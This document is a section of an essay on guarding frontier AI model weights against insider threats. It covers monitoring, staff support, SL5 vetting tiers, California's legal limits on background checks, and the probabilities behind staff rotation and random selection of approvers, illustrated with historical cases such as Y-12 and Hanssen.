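Monitoring for harmful actions doesn't depend on motive, so it can catch a planted agent or a frightened employee as well as an angry one. For people in controlling roles, useful alerts would cover policy edits, changes to the approver list, and signatures that don't match an approved release. With a dozen people to watch, someone can investigate every alert.

That only works if most alerts are meaningful. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at Y-12, a US site that stores weapons-grade uranium, and set off several alarms. A new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking them.

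Insiders also learn when monitoring is weak. At a Russian nuclear institute, fumes from the building next door set off an American-made radiation detector every Thursday, so staff switched it off on Thursdays and relied on a less sensitive Russian one. Bunn and Sagan note that every insider knew this. An engineer who knows that nobody reads the signing log at weekends has a similar advantage.

Integrity tests, which RAND requires at SL4, put a temptation in front of employees and record how they respond. They mainly identify people who would take a bribe or break rules for personal gain. They do little to identify someone who would break the rules only to protect a child.

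The people who run such tests must not warn the people taking them. For years the contractor that guarded Y-12 got top marks in mock attacks because its managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. The contractor earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance.

### Protecting and supporting people under pressure

Personal protection is the main defence against coercion, which screening can't prevent. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves took the families of two managers hostage and forced both managers to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager with joining the plot, but a court acquitted him.

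A developer with two approvers has the same weakness. It could require a third approval from someone in another city and give approvers a discreet way to signal that they are acting under threat. The waiting period that RAND recommends for changes to sensitive code would also help, because kidnappers would have to hold their hostages longer and the developer would have more time to notice.

Support at work addresses grievances and can make staff harder for outsiders to recruit. In the sabotage study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92% of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, dispute, demotion or transfer. They recommend complaint procedures that lead to action, recognition for good work, and dealing with bullying managers, none of which costs much. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how much disgruntlement contributes to more serious acts, such as stealing nuclear material.

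Helping staff with debt, illness or threats to relatives removes some of the vulnerabilities a recruiter looks for. They will ask for help only if they don't expect to lose their jobs for asking. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, a review of 35 years of personnel security research, also stresses human and social measures rather than purely technical ones.

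### The tiers in the SL5 draft

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues combines several of these measures in five sensitivity levels, with vetting, monitoring and restrictions increasing as the level rises.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | What the person accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background disclosure form and basic checks | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | A confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
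| 3 | Deeper checks | Closer monitoring | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the person and with referees | Closer still | Also two-person approval and notice of travel |
| 5 | The same interviews, with the most frequent rescreening | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also special rules for weight custodians and restrictions after leaving |

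People at level 1 are rescreened every 18 months, and those at level 5 every 13 months. Only people at level 5 may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. The disclosure form is modeled on the US government's security clearance form, but a private employer can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use.

Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest private companies can get to a government clearance. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later version of the draft's screening rule, lets developers either use the five-level system or enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates candidates itself. The partnership gives the strongest assurance but may need new laws.

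The draft leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. The records needed to confirm a candidate's past may be in the country whose intelligence service the developer is worried about. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure how much monitoring is feasible under California's privacy and background-check laws, or under the Illinois law on biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans.

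### What a private employer may check

Private companies in the United States may not use polygraphs, although the government may, according to IT World Canada. Companies can commission background reports on candidates. In California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to do this must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written consent, and let the candidate request a copy of the report, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

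These rules protect ordinary applicants from false reports that they would otherwise never see. The rules also cause a problem for counterintelligence, because a spy could read the report and learn what had aroused suspicion. Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told the Senate committee that the law can stop companies from checking candidates for foreign influence.

The federal government could run the sensitive part of the check and send the company only a recommendation. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told US defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, partly to help with personnel vetting, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Government vetting would give developers access to better information. But a candidate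 might lose a job because of evidence that neither the candidate nor the employer could examine, and the government would gain influence over who controls the weights.

A developer could instead avoid hiring foreigners for these posts, but that would shrink the pool of candidates. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Enclave engineers are a different group, but there are few of them, and excluding a large share would make it harder to find independent reviewers.

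Nationality is also a crude guide to loyalty. Ames, Hanssen, Montes and Mobley were all Americans. Just Security favours the approach in US arms export rules, which is to screen people for substantive contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel or business ties. This is fairer and closer to the actual risk, but it relies partly on honest answers. Prosecutors say the OpenAI engineer Alfozan received approaches from a Saudi royal, but a reporting rule would have revealed them only if he had reported them.

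Some US senators have argued that vetting is inadequate for Chinese nationals at the Energy Department's laboratories. According to MeriTalk, their letter said that the department had more Chinese nationals than it could vet, that checks might miss political affiliations, and that China could pressure people later. MeriTalk also reported that Congress has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the department's national security laboratories. The risk of later pressure is serious, but it applies equally to a US citizen with parents in one of those countries. A nationality ban would not cover that citizen, whereas protection and support would help citizens and foreign staff alike.

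Depending on foreign staff also risks sudden absences. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models. Anthropic suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. A similar order covering enclave code or signing systems could remove several approvers on the same day.

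Even lawful checks will drive away some good candidates. The top levels of the SL5 draft would require engineers to disclose their private lives in detail, accept close monitoring and report their travel, while a rival might require none of this. A developer can lose fewer candidates by reserving the strictest checks for controlling roles, which is much easier with 20 people than with 1,000.

### Mandatory leave

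Banks often require staff in sensitive jobs to take two consecutive weeks off each year, because many frauds need constant attention, such as altering records before each audit. A colleague who covers the job may notice something odd.

Stealing isolated weights may need no such upkeep. Someone who has already copied the encrypted file needs the key released only once, and a stand-in who arrives a month later can't undo that. Leave is more useful against slow theft. If hardware limits outgoing data to 5% of the weights' size per year, leaking a tenth of a model takes two years, and the thief may have to hide evidence throughout. A stand-in could also find altered logs or an unexplained exception in the key release policy.

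Having a group member take leave has little downside if another member covers for them, but a stand-in from outside the group becomes one more person who can expose the weights.

### How rotation changes the risk

Rotation replaces people permanently. This interrupts a recruiter who is slowly cultivating one engineer, but each replacement gives an adversary another chance to place an agent. Suppose 0.5% of appointees are placed agents. If 20 people stay for five years, the chance that at least one is an agent is 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5%. If the developer replaces all 20 people each year, it appoints 100 over the same period, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%.

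Placed agents would spend the same expected time in the posts whether staff serve for five years or rotate annually. Long tenure brings a smaller chance of an agent who stays for five years, and annual rotation a larger chance of one who stays for a year. The two might be equally bad for a fraud that takes years, but with weights a single successful release can be enough, so the number of agents matters more than how long they stay.

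Requiring two approvers lowers the danger under both arrangements. Over the five years, the chance that two agents hold posts at the same time is 0.45% with long tenure and 2.2% with annual rotation.

The risk of being recruited may instead rise over time, because friendships, debts and grievances take time to develop. Suppose each person's chance of being recruited is 0.1% in the first year and rises by 0.2 percentage points a year, reaching 0.9% in the fifth. The table compares three arrangements over five years, starting with 20 new appointees.

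| Arrangement | People appointed | At least one placed agent | At least one recruit | Either | Former holders in year five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 20 | 9.5% | 39% | 45% | 0 |
| Five posts change each year | 40 | 18% | 26% | 39% | 20 |
| All posts change each year | 100 | 39% | 9.5% | 45% | 80 |

Partial rotation is slightly better, but only because recruitment is assumed to become more likely the longer someone stays. If each person's yearly chance of being recruited is a constant 0.5%, the chance that at least one is recruited over five years is 39% under all three arrangements, and keeping everyone is best. Long tenure is also better for a developer that fears placed agents more than patient recruiters.

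The historical cases don't settle the choice between long tenure and turnover. The xz attack is a reason for long tenure, since the attacker was a newcomer who took over work from an established maintainer. Smirnov, Hanssen and Karzai's guard were all long-serving insiders, which is a reason for some turnover. These cases became well known because security failed, so they can't show how often either arrangement works.

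Two cases show how rotation can go wrong. Hanssen avoided moves within the FBI that would have required a polygraph, so a developer that uses rotation for security must make it compulsory. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas after openly defending suicide bombers for years. The Army had transferred him there from another base, where officers knew that another command would soon have to deal with him. His formal reviews were all positive despite his poor work, and the Army destroyed his more detailed local file when he left. Bunn and Sagan report that the military uses the phrase "packaged for export" when poor performers are given good reviews so that another command will take them.

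A developer would therefore need to pass any concerns on to the next manager. It should also explain transfers carefully, because an unwanted transfer was one of the bad events that preceded sabotage. A new reviewer also knows the code less well than the person who left, so frequent rotation may let more harmful changes through.

### People who have left controlling roles

Annual rotation would leave 80 former holders after five years, four times the number of current holders. The developer can cancel their accounts immediately and replace any signing key they could have copied. But former holders still know how the loader works, which checks people skip, and perhaps which former colleagues are in debt. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list hiring or questioning former employees among the ways to obtain a developer's knowledge.

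A former holder is worth less to an adversary than a current one, who can still approve a change. But former holders may have weaker loyalty to the company and no longer receive its protection. The SL5 draft places restrictions on people who leave its top level, but California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A developer there can still hold former holders to confidentiality, keep warning them about suspicious approaches, and give them someone to call. The warnings and contact would be far easier to provide for 20 former holders than for 80.

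### Choosing approvers at random

Random assignment makes approvers less predictable without appointing anyone new. Suppose two of 20 approvers are corrupt. If people submitting changes choose their own approvers, the two can approve a harmful change whenever they like. If software picks two of the 20 at random, the chance that it picks both corrupt ones is 1 in 190.

Collusion is harder if the software draws the approvers' names only after the author has submitted the final version of a change. With 48 decisions a year, the corrupt pair has a 22% chance of being drawn together at least once. If they learn of their assignment before the change is submitted, they can wait for that day and slip in something harmful. With the later draw, an accomplice has to submit the harmful change before knowing who will review it, and in 189 cases out of 190 at least one honest approver will read it.

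The switched-off radiation detector and Hanssen's ability to avoid certain moves both suggest that unpredictability is useful, because insiders plan around routines. But whoever controls the software that randomly assigns approvers could rig it, so the developer must protect it as carefully as the approver list. Random assignment also works less well in a very small group, since with five approvers the chance of drawing a given corrupt pair is 1 in 10.
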